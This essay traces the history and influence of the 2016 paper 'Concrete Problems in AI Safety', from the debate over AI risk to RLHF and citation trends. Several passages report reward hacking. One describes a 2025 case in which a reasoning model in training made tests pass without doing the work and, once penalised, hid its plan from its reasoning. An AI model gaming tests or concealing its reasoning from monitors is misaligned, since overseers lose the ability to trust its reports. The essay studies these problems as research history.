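A cascade should spread a concern fastest of all, because a few visible endorsements, or just one from a respected leader, can start it. Adoption should also be shallow, in that mentions and stated agreement would rise long before research did, and many adopters would be unable to explain the concern. In Field's survey, most experts endorsed worry about catastrophic risk but had barely heard of one of the main arguments for it. This looks somewhat like a cascade, although people can have good reasons for a worry without knowing the specialist terms. In both cases, the evidence against a cascade would be researchers who tested the concern for themselves before taking it up and stayed interested after disappointing results.

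If prominent people spread these concerns, uptake should be concentrated among their students, coauthors and new colleagues, and weaker among people with no such ties. Studies of prestige also give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Prizes confer about as much prestige as science has to offer, and after ten years prizewinning topics were on average 25% to 55% ahead of comparable topics. Some of that lead may come from the prize committees' foresight. If safety or fairness increased its share of machine learning several times over within five years, ordinary prestige is unlikely to be the only cause.

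## How Concrete Problems in AI Safety recast a disputed worry as machine-learning research

When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, well-known people had been arguing in public for about two years over whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. The paper mostly stayed out of that argument. It described five ways a machine-learning system could do harm by accident and suggested experiments on each.

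### The dispute before the paper

The two writers most closely associated with the worry, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, came from outside machine learning. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the safety of very advanced AI in abstract terms. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) explains the concern that people might deploy a system more intelligent than themselves with badly specified objectives, and be unable to predict or reverse the results. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was predicting that machines would become malicious. By mid-2015, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were among those who feared that AI might lead to disaster (Fortune, 2015).

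Many people who built AI systems were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in early 2015, in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. This was partly because he thought the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but he also said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." A list of useful things to do could answer this second complaint without settling when advanced AI would arrive.

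The two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. At the NIPS conference in December 2015, Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, instead of Mars as he had before. But Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that he also said somebody should be doing long-term safety research, even if it was not his cup of tea. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, told the same audience that safety was both overblown and underemphasised. He thought the media made the risks sound imminent when they were not, but that the research problems were hard and deserved more resources. In March 2016, Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported on another talk in which Ng used the Mars comparison again.

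The most organised attempt to bring the two sides together was a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from technology, kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat outside the meeting what others had said. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Most sessions were about economics, law and the route to human-level AI. One was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves far beyond human ability, was science or fiction. Bostrom and Musk spoke in that session, and Legg and Yudkowsky joined the panel.

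An open letter followed within a week. It called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and said there were concrete research directions to pursue today. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) names some of the first 70 or so signatories, including DeepMind's founders, Norvig, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tom Dietterich, president of the main association of AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 8,000 signatories. The letter was easy to sign because even a researcher who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could support work on robust systems.

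Musk then gave $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, writes that the agreement among leading researchers prompted the donation, though Musk had also spoken at the conference and was already concerned about AI safety. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round, and FLI chose 37 to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 of this. Dietterich won a grant to study how a system can behave cautiously in situations its designers did not anticipate, a problem close to one in the 2016 paper.

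This history doesn't fit the two-step account well. If the 2016 paper was the trigger, it should have come before prominent researchers took safety seriously, but many of them had publicly endorsed safety research 17 months earlier. The paper was also partly a product of that earlier campaign. Two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, and one of the FLI grants supported Christiano. His proposal for that grant, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, was to train systems on what a human operator would have done if involved.

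### Five kinds of accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from a machine-learning system when people give it the wrong objective, are careless about how it learns, or make other mistakes in building it. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system caused harm the designer did not expect. The system need not be malicious or especially intelligent, so the definition covers a household robot as well as a superintelligence. It excludes deliberate misuse, which Amodei and colleagues list with privacy, fairness and security as related subjects that deserve work of their own.

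*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by what went wrong. The formal objective may be wrong, so that a system would do harm even if it pursued that objective perfectly. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the system has to extrapolate from limited feedback. Or the objective may be fine, but the system behaves badly while learning, or because it learned from poor or unrepresentative data. The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems that can cause such accidents.

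**Negative side effects** come from a mistaken objective. If a robot earns a reward only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase that stands in the way. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything a robot might damage. A more general approach is to penalise change itself. The penalty could be some measure of the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the room's current state, sₜ, and its starting state, s₀. But this would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. To test whether a general penalty is enough, Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with a simple simulated world where an agent (a system that chooses actions) must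 move a block past many vases. The vases would be in new places every time, and nobody would tell the agent to avoid them.

**Reward hacking**, which Shah called reward gaming, also comes from a mistaken objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can turn off its vision. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because cleaning an office normally takes a lot of bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. In an earlier laboratory experiment, researchers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would keep time, and the program produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes experiments with a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it seems to be doing well. An agent passes if it keeps working on the real task.

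**Scalable oversight** is the problem of training a system when people can't check its true objective often. A cleaning robot should throw away a candy wrapper but not a stray phone. Nobody would want a robot that asked about every object, so it has to learn which easily observed clues predict what people would say, and when those clues are unreliable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests an experiment in which the reward is hidden from an agent in a random 90% of training episodes, but the agent is graded on all of them. Researchers could begin with a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then move on to Atari games.

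**Safe exploration** is the problem of avoiding harm while a system learns. A cleaning robot should try new ways to mop, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers training a robot helicopter can program an emergency maneuver for when it gets too close to the ground, but only because they know about that danger in advance. Amodei and colleagues propose a set of simulated environments with many kinds of pitfall, regular enough that a careful agent could predict them but varied enough that it could not just memorise them.

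**Distributional shift** means that a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. A robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Such systems are often as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers. The proposed test is to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and try it on noisy or accented speech. It may make more errors there, but its confidence should fall to match, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

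Little of this was new. Safe exploration already had a large technical literature. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, had written about low-impact agents in 2012, and MIRI had studied agents that tamper with their own rewards. The 2016 paper added a shared vocabulary and a set of experiments that a doctoral student could start within weeks. In the Bass model, this kind of help speeds up imitation.

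### The appeal to sceptics

Two months after the paper came out, Conn (2016, *Transcript*) published an interview for FLI in which Dario Amodei, one of the two lead authors, explained the thinking behind it. Amodei had found useful technical work on such failures, but it was scattered across largely unrelated literatures and much of it was out of date. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and found their work thought-provoking but too far from any system he could study. The paper was meant for the "middle space" between these two bodies of work, and dealt with systems that people were already building or would probably build within a few years.

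In the interview, Amodei took his examples from products. He had worked on speech recognition at Baidu and knew that a system could be nearly as good as a person on clear American speech but terrible on an unfamiliar accent. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas, which he blamed partly on training data in which nearly all the people were white. People could want to prevent such failures without believing anything about superintelligence. The photo incident could also serve as an example in a paper on fairness, since the software harmed one group because the data included so few of its members.

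*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also distances itself from earlier warnings. It argues that extreme scenarios can lead to needlessly speculative discussion, and it lists Bostrom's institute and MIRI under "Futurist Community". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote on Google's research blog that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and called the five problems "minor issues today".

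The framing of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was deliberate. In a later interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei recalled that many machine-learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, or worried that any talk of safety would encourage that fear. He wanted problems that were mild in current systems and severe in future ones, so that researchers could test their ideas on the mild version and update their methods as systems improved. He also thought the research should not be specific to AGI, because nobody could experiment on a system that did not exist.

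The authors' employers also helped. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Google and OpenAI both promoted the paper on their blogs. OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016) addressed the practical complaint, noting that many machine-learning researchers "have wondered just how much safety research can be done today".

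### First reactions

Amodei told his FLI interviewer that the reaction to the paper had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected, among journalists, AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk. He said he had yet to meet anyone who thought nobody should work on these problems. This is a lead author's own account, given early on to an organisation that had helped fund one of his coauthors. People who thought the paper was a waste of time may not have told him so.

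Amodei's main example of a converted sceptic was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a vocal critic of warnings about long-term risk. Amodei quoted Etzioni as saying that these were the right people asking the right questions. MIT Technology Review, which had interviewed Etzioni when the paper came out, printed the rest of the remark: "As for the right answers—time will tell." Etzioni had complained that discussions of AI's dangers were too vague for scientists to engage with. He now thought the scenarios were specific enough for real research, but he was unsure whether the experiments would be of practical use, so his welcome was more guarded than Amodei's version suggests.

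Most of the other recorded praise came from people who were already convinced. Krakovna (2016), who had helped to found FLI and had given the authors detailed comments on the text, called the paper a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*. MIRI called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda", even though the authors had just classed MIRI as futurist. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was very excited about the paper, and disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. These reactions are weak evidence of what the wider field thought, but they do suggest that the authors could appeal to sceptics without alienating the people who were already worried.

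By mid-2017 Amodei had moved to OpenAI, and he gave Wiblin a more mixed report of opinion there. Most of his colleagues thought safety was worth thinking about, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. The paper and a follow-up study had changed some minds, while other colleagues saw the same work as ordinary machine learning with no obvious connection to AGI. At OpenAI, which had made safe AI one of its founding goals, three or four of about 55 people were doing technical safety research.

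### Did the paper leave out the main worry?

One objection is that the paper won acceptance by dropping the claim that people had rejected. Etzioni, for example, welcomed the paper, but less than five months later, in November 2016, he was publicly arguing with Dafoe and Russell over whether AI posed an existential risk at all. He had accepted the research problems without accepting the worry that had led some of the paper's authors to them. Similarly, a researcher could spend years on all five problems and still fail the third test in Shah's forecast, because working on them does not commit anyone to holding back superintelligent AGI.

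The narrower framing may also change which solutions look good enough. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda from MIRI, insist that solutions must also apply to systems much more capable than today's. They consider a method unsatisfactory in the long run if it works only because the system has not yet discovered a particular fact or strategy. Mounting the cleaning robot's camera on the ceiling, for example, would stop it from covering the lens only until it learned to use a ladder. Amodei and colleagues suggest planting a tempting loophole as a trip wire and shutting the system down if it exploits the loophole. They concede that this too could fail, because a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and cheat less obviously.

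Amodei replied that the extreme cases are the same problems in a much more powerful system. A robot breaks a vase because its objective doesn't account for vases, and a superintelligent system might destroy things that people need to survive for the same reason. Amodei told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, though he disagreed with people at MIRI who considered this the default outcome. He also accepted that powerful systems would almost certainly have some problems of their own, and he was much less confident that anyone could identify those in advance.

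This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't really answer the objection about persuasion. The link between the vase and the catastrophe changes people's views only if they notice it and find it plausible. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" played down the link to get a hearing, and some of Amodei's own colleagues could not see it a year later.

The reframing also makes the paper's influence harder to measure. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a July 2017 blog post, jefftk (2017) recorded Amodei's view that safety work should be valuable as ordinary machine-learning research, even to someone with no long-term concerns. jefftk asked whether companies would pay for this work anyway, since they want systems that do what people intend. Amodei thought they would pay for too little of it, because much of the benefit would come later, and that researchers' personal interests had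 a large effect on which topics were explored. He may well have been right, but the more useful a problem is for building products, the less we can infer from later growth in research on it about whether some researchers persuaded others to take it up.

### Standing or argument?

Etzioni complimented both the people and the questions. The people's standing came mostly from their employers. Amodei had been in the field for only a couple of years, and MIT Technology Review presented the paper as Google's attempt to find a middle way. Legg, Norvig and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had all given detailed feedback, and their names in the acknowledgements added some prestige. The same paper by six unknown students would surely have received less press coverage.

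Prestige alone had not been enough to persuade skeptics, though. The open letter of January 2015 had far more prestige behind it than the paper did, with thousands of signatories, including several of the most senior people in AI. Yet Ng made his Mars comparison after the letter came out, and was still making it 14 months later. The letter called for research and referred readers to a broad document on priorities, which discussed accidents only briefly. The paper set out which experiment to run first. Etzioni said he welcomed it because it was specific, a reason based on the paper's argument rather than Google's prestige.

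Christiano and Steinhardt had already made much the same argument without Google's backing, in informal essays that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits as an inspiration. If machine-learning researchers had widely taken up those essays before June 2016, Google's name would look unimportant. But blog posts attract few formal citations, so finding none would be weak evidence that researchers had ignored the essays.

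The timing was favorable too. OpenAI had launched in December 2015, the FLI grants were under way, and eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* noted that DeepMind and Oxford researchers had announced work on a "kill switch" for AI systems barely two weeks before. Krakovna described the paper at the time as part of a trend. The standing of its authors probably got the paper noticed, and the form of its argument let sceptics approve of it without changing their minds about superintelligence. But any competent paper on the subject from a leading laboratory that summer would probably have received some of the same welcome.

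## What happened to the paper's citations and to its five problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar by late 2025, a high figure for a preprint that has no experiments or theorems and was never published at a conference or in a journal. Its five problems have had very different histories. Work on scalable oversight led to the training method behind ChatGPT, while research on side effects seems to have stayed small.

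### Who cites the paper

The paper's citation total doesn't show when the citations came, but the number of safety papers published each year gives a rough idea. There were few in the early years. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which catalogues research on the safety of AI powerful enough to change society drastically, lists 92 technical papers in conventional formats from 2019 and 82 from 2020. Its compilers could not explain the fall, but suspected the pandemic or gaps in their own collection. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers at major AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

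A keyword search of arXiv, the repository where most machine-learning preprints appear, finds 7,672 distinct safety papers from 2021 to 2025, 78% of them from the last two years. If safety papers had cited the 2016 paper at a constant rate, 78% of their citations over that period would also date from 2024 and 2025. The rate probably fell as newer research agendas appeared, but it would have had to fall about tenfold to offset the growth in papers. Citations therefore probably grew fastest after large language models arrived, rather than in the first years after publication.

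Even if all 3,661 citations came from the 7,672 papers in the same search, more than half of those papers would not cite it, which limits how standard a reference it can be called. Some technical papers of the same period have been cited more. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a 2015 paper on inputs designed to fool a model, already had more than 6,000 citations by early 2022.

That figure comes from Toner and Acharya (2022), *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, which used a map that groups scientific papers by their citation links. Toner and Acharya looked for groups of papers on robustness (keeping systems reliable in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a system learn its objective from people), and found eight, containing 15,197 papers in total. They did not include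 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the foundational papers they identified for any of the eight. It appeared in a ninth group, a mixed collection of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, where it was the second most cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Five years after the paper came out, its citation links were apparently strongest with general writing about AI risk, which its authors had tried hard to keep their distance from. One would expect that writing to contain more mentions of the paper than experiments based on it. The map puts each paper in only one group, though, so plenty of technical papers may cite this one too.

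Papers that cite the 2016 paper rely on it to very different degrees. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, list it in a table as one of eight general surveys of the field, and cite it again to say that a system learning in the real world must avoid catastrophic mistakes. Their study would look much the same without either citation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, takes its definitions of the problems partly from the 2016 paper, but names seven other works alongside it. A few papers depend on it heavily. Valenzuela and colleagues found that 14.6% of citations in computational linguistics used or extended the cited work. At that rate, about 535 later works would have used or extended the 2016 paper. The true figure could well be lower, because a research agenda is easier to mention than to reuse.

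### How researchers redrew the list

Other researchers soon reorganised the five problems. In 2018, DeepMind researchers published a scheme that divided safety into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). Reward hacking fits under specification, and safe exploration and distributional shift fit under robustness, but assurance corresponds to none of the five. In 2019, the workshop *Safe Machine Learning* used the same scheme at ICLR, one of the three main general machine-learning conferences. The workshop also invited people who worked on fairness and security, which the 2016 paper had set aside as related subjects.

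Schulman and Steinhardt, two of the original authors, then helped Hendrycks and Carlini write a replacement. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) grouped its revised list of problems under four headings. Robustness and alignment included much of what was on the original list. Monitoring was largely new, and included searching models for hidden functions. For example, someone might secretly train a face-recognition system to open the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry. Systemic safety was about using machine learning against wider dangers, such as cyberattacks on the organisations that run AI systems.

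The tone had changed as well. In 2016, Olah had called the five problems minor issues in current systems. The 2021 agenda emphasized long-term risks and rare disasters. Instead of a cleaning robot, its examples were the stock-market crash of May 2010 and the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people. Perhaps researchers could now raise such risks with colleagues without losing their interest. However, Hendrycks and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," wrote that researchers accepted the importance of safety but often could not tell which problems to work on or how to make progress. The earlier paper was meant to fix that, so by their account it had only partly succeeded.

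### Side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift

In 2017, DeepMind researchers led by Jan Leike built something close to the simulated world that the 2016 paper had proposed for testing side effects. Their *AI Safety Gridworlds* gave an agent simple tasks on a grid. In one, the shortest route involved pushing a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. Other grids tested reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift.

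Krakovna, who had commented on drafts of the 2016 paper and later joined DeepMind, worked with colleagues there on an alternative to penalising every change. Their 2018 proposal penalised only the loss of options. Let R(x; s) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. If sₜ is the current state and s′ₜ is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing, the penalty is the average over all possible states s of

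max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The agent receives almost no penalty for moving a chair, because it can move it back. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. If those make up half of all states, and the agent could easily have reached them before, the penalty is 0.5. Nobody can list the possible states of a real office, let alone those of the internet, so the method needs approximations outside small worlds. Juric and colleagues described research on side effects as only just beginning in early 2020. This research appears to have remained a specialty of people who were already close to the safety community, and it was of little use to the developers of chatbots, whose main output was text.

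Researchers were already studying safe exploration before 2016, and the paper seems to have contributed more to the field's tools than to its size. On the day the paper came out, OpenAI reported that some of its problems were already being added to Gym, a widely used toolkit of simulated environments. In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots had to reach goals among randomly placed hazards, including vases. They treated the problem as constrained reinforcement learning, an older framework in which the agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a fixed limit. Because the limit is separate from the reward, the designer no longer has to decide how many points to deduct for a broken vase.

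Juric and colleagues counted papers up to 2019 in three databases, tuning their searches until about 90% of the results were relevant. They found that work on safe exploration was growing but was still one of the smaller topics in technical safety. Language models then drew attention away from it. A model that learns by writing answers in a closed computer environment can try almost anything without harming anyone, so its developers had less need to make it explore cautiously.

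Distributional shift is the hardest to assess, since the idea was already widespread. Toner and Acharya left the term out of their search because too many areas of machine learning use it. Their robustness groups contained almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017. The discovery of adversarial examples is a likelier trigger for this growth than the 2016 paper. The groups consisted mostly of work on adversarial examples, which were not one of the five problems, and their two most cited papers, from 2014 and 2015, had introduced the subject. The discovery gave researchers a startling demonstration (a photograph of a school bus that a network confidently labelled an ostrich) and an experiment that anyone with an image classifier could repeat.

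The goal that Amodei and colleagues set for this problem, a system whose confidence falls on unfamiliar data, was still unmet in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues listed it as an unsolved problem and noted that anomaly detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag random noise.

### Reward hacking becomes an everyday problem

Juric and colleagues also listed reward hacking among the smallest topics. They thought it attracted less attention because it concerned long-term goals more than current products. Within a few years, reward hacking was a routine nuisance for companies training language models.

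The reason is how those companies trained them. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model only imitates human judgement, so a language model trained for long enough will produce answers that score well without being good. For example, longer answers often score higher whether or not the extra length helps.

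Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in 2022. To avoid paying people for endless comparisons, they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the imitations and checked the results with the original. Let d be the distance between the optimised answers and the starting model's (the square root of a standard statistical measure, the KL divergence). When they generated many answers and kept the one the imitation liked best, the true score was approximately

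d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score therefore rises until d reaches α/2β and then declines. At α/β the whole gain has gone, though the imitation still reports improvement. Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, put off the decline.

A newer method replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This avoids the reward model's errors, but the model being trained can cheat on the tests. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a reasoning model in training had learned to make tests pass without doing the work, in some cases by having the program quit before the tests ran. The plan often appeared in the model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements, the model learned to leave them out and continued to cheat. The 2016 paper had warned that a capable system might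 recognise a trap and cheat less obviously, and this is a mild version of that behaviour.

By September 2026, a standard textbook on RLHF had a chapter on over-optimization, the name practitioners often use for a system that pursues an imperfect reward too far. Developers could see that the problem was real without being persuaded, because it was making their models worse.

### From scalable oversight to RLHF

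Training machines on human feedback is older than the 2016 paper. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it back to Cobot, a program that learned from the rewards and punishments users gave it in a text-based online world. Other early systems added human feedback to the task's own reward. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s, used human feedback as the only reward. A person watched the agent and signalled approval or disapproval, and the agent learned to predict those signals and act on the predictions.

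Many of the people who worked on such methods had no particular interest in AI risk. Toner and Acharya found 4,039 papers in their three reward-learning groups and judged that much of the work was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users. The three most cited papers dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Two were about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers from someone's behavior what reward the person seems to be pursuing. Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, co-wrote both. Publications in these groups grew more steadily through the 2010s than those on robustness and did not surge after 2016.

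The work that led to today's language models began a year after the agenda, with two of the same authors. In June 2017, Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment, so that the total rewards R(A) and R(B) of two clips predicted the choice:

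probability that a person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the totals are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A is ahead by one point, it is 73%, and by two points, 88%. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions match people's actual choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns to earn the predicted reward through ordinary reinforcement learning. People compare clips of its new behavior, which keeps the predictions relevant as the agent improves.

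The 2017 study closely resembles the experiment that the 2016 paper had proposed for scalable oversight. The proposal was to hide the reward in 90% of episodes, but in the study the agents never saw it, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what they did. The agents still learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task nobody knew how to write a reward for, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

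Concern about safety clearly motivated at least some of the researchers. Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017), in *Learning from human preferences*, announced the method as a step towards safe AI, because a simple stand-in for a complex goal can lead to dangerous behavior. In the conversation that jefftk recorded the following month, Amodei said that the difficulty of specifying goals mostly limited what people could do with learning systems at the time. He said it would become dangerous if systems became very good at predicting and acting while people still had little practice in giving them goals.

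The same group continued this work in three 2018 papers, which are listed in *Dario Amodei*, a bibliography of Amodei's work. One combined preferences with human demonstrations in Atari games. The other two dealt with tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and in amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to AI assistants. Both methods are closer to what researchers now mean by scalable oversight. In 2016, the main difficulty was that human judgement was expensive. RLHF greatly reduced that problem, but it doesn't help much when the judge can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

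OpenAI applied the preference method to language in 2019, using GPT-2. In 2020 it trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred their summaries to those of much larger models trained only to imitate human ones. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT extended the method to instructions of all kinds. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Christiano co-wrote all three papers, Amodei the first two and Schulman the third. In April 2022, Amodei's new company, Anthropic, published a similar study of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 31 authors for it, including Amodei and Olah. So four of the six people who wrote the 2016 agenda worked directly on applying human feedback to language models.

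Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of such training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model trained only to predict internet text names George W. Bush, then continues with text about a governor, a senator, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model that has also been through RLHF and related training answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert credits RLHF with making possible the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

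Many papers followed. The first column below shows the number of arXiv papers that mention RLHF, reward models or related methods of training on preferences. The second shows the earlier count of safety papers broken down by year.

| Year | RLHF and related methods | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

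Papers on RLHF and related methods increased 71-fold in four years, compared with 11-fold for papers on safety. Some of the increase comes from new vocabulary, because the search includes a term that did not exist until 2023, "direct preference optimization", which is a simpler method without a separate reward model. But new names can't account for most of the increase, and the sharpest relative jump came in the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

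### Usefulness or concern?

Work on RLHF grew slowly at first. Four years after the 2017 study, RLHF was the subject of about two papers a month. If the 2016 paper had set off a wave of outside influence, work on its problems should have grown fastest soon after it appeared. Slow imitation could produce a long quiet period followed by rapid growth, but it would be a coincidence for the rapid growth to begin just as a very successful product demonstrated the method.

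In 2026, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who worked on alignment before it was popular, argued that most AI researchers came to the subject because its methods were useful for large language models, not out of intellectual curiosity or fear of extinction. GPT-3, released in 2020, had many of the abilities of later systems, but using them took specialised skill, and people who wanted to do so found that they had an alignment problem. Within a few years, a field that had mostly dismissed the problem accepted it as a central technical one, usually while maintaining that it posed no existential risk.

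Krueger also recalls a period when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had this conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended, and had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. If that was typical, interest was moving up the academic hierarchy, the reverse of what the two-step account predicts. The students may still have been following someone prominent outside their departments, perhaps at OpenAI or DeepMind.

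Krueger's account is one person's recollection. He puts the surge in 2020, but the paper counts barely changed until 2023. Students and people in industry may have changed course before the change appeared in publications, or he may have noticed a change among the people around him well before it reached the wider field.

The fate of the five problems is better evidence for his explanation, because it is close to a natural experiment. The same authors recommended all five in the same paper, with the same employers behind them. If their prominence had been the main cause, the problems should have received about equal attention, or at least attention unrelated to their commercial value. But research grew enormously on the problems that got in the way of selling language models, while side effects and safe exploration, which mostly didn't, got much less attention. Five problems are a small sample,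 and some were easier to work on than others. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if researchers took up the problems they ran into.

When Perez looked through the most cited language researchers in 2020, he recognised hardly anyone sympathetic to safety concerns. Three years later, training on human preferences was one of the busiest topics in their subfield. It's very unlikely that so many of them had come to worry about superintelligence in between, and they could work on the topic without that worry. Lambert's textbook presents RLHF mainly as a way to give models a reliable and engaging manner, and its 17 chapters include one section devoted to misalignment.

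Usefulness explains why thousands of people adopted RLHF once it worked, but not why a few had spent years developing it when no product depended on it. In 2017, agents learning backflips had no obvious market. The people working on them, who included DeepMind's safety team and two people who had co-written a safety agenda, said they were doing it for safety. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which Krueger helped write, then set out a longer program built on the same idea. When language models became good enough to need such a method, OpenAI already had one, along with people who knew how to use it.

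Both explanations are probably right, but about different people. Researchers who were worried about advanced AI did much of the early work, and practical need then spread the method to everyone else, though not necessarily the worry. In terms of the four levels of uptake, RLHF led to a great deal of research and a lasting change in practice, with no sign that either required agreement about the risk. In a sense this was what Amodei had planned, since he wanted safety research to be worth doing even for someone with no long-term concerns, but Shah's forecast was about agreement on the risk.

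### If nobody had written it

Christiano and Amodei seem much more important to the history of RLHF than the paper does. Christiano had proposed training systems on human oversight in a 2015 grant application, and Amodei had his own reasons to work on goals that are hard to specify. Nothing suggests that either needed the paper's agenda to do the 2017 study, though writing it may have helped them find collaborators or justify the time to their employers.

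Their later careers strengthen that impression. Amodei became OpenAI's vice president of research, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and went on to run Anthropic, where Olah also works. Shah describes prominent researchers being persuaded after they hear about a concern, but here people who already had the concern became prominent and could then put their ideas into practice at companies whose methods others copied. Counting papers or products would make this look like the spread of an idea, even though these researchers didn't have to change their minds.

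One of the authors has roughly estimated how long the field would have taken to do similar work anyway. In the comments on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a reader called Jacob, whose description of his own papers identifies him as Steinhardt, argued for including several early studies of robustness. One of the compilers doubted that they belonged, thinking they would have been done even if no researcher had cared about transformative AI. Steinhardt disagreed, but granted that similar papers would probably have come out within three years. He added that most of the database's papers from DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI would also fail such a strict test.

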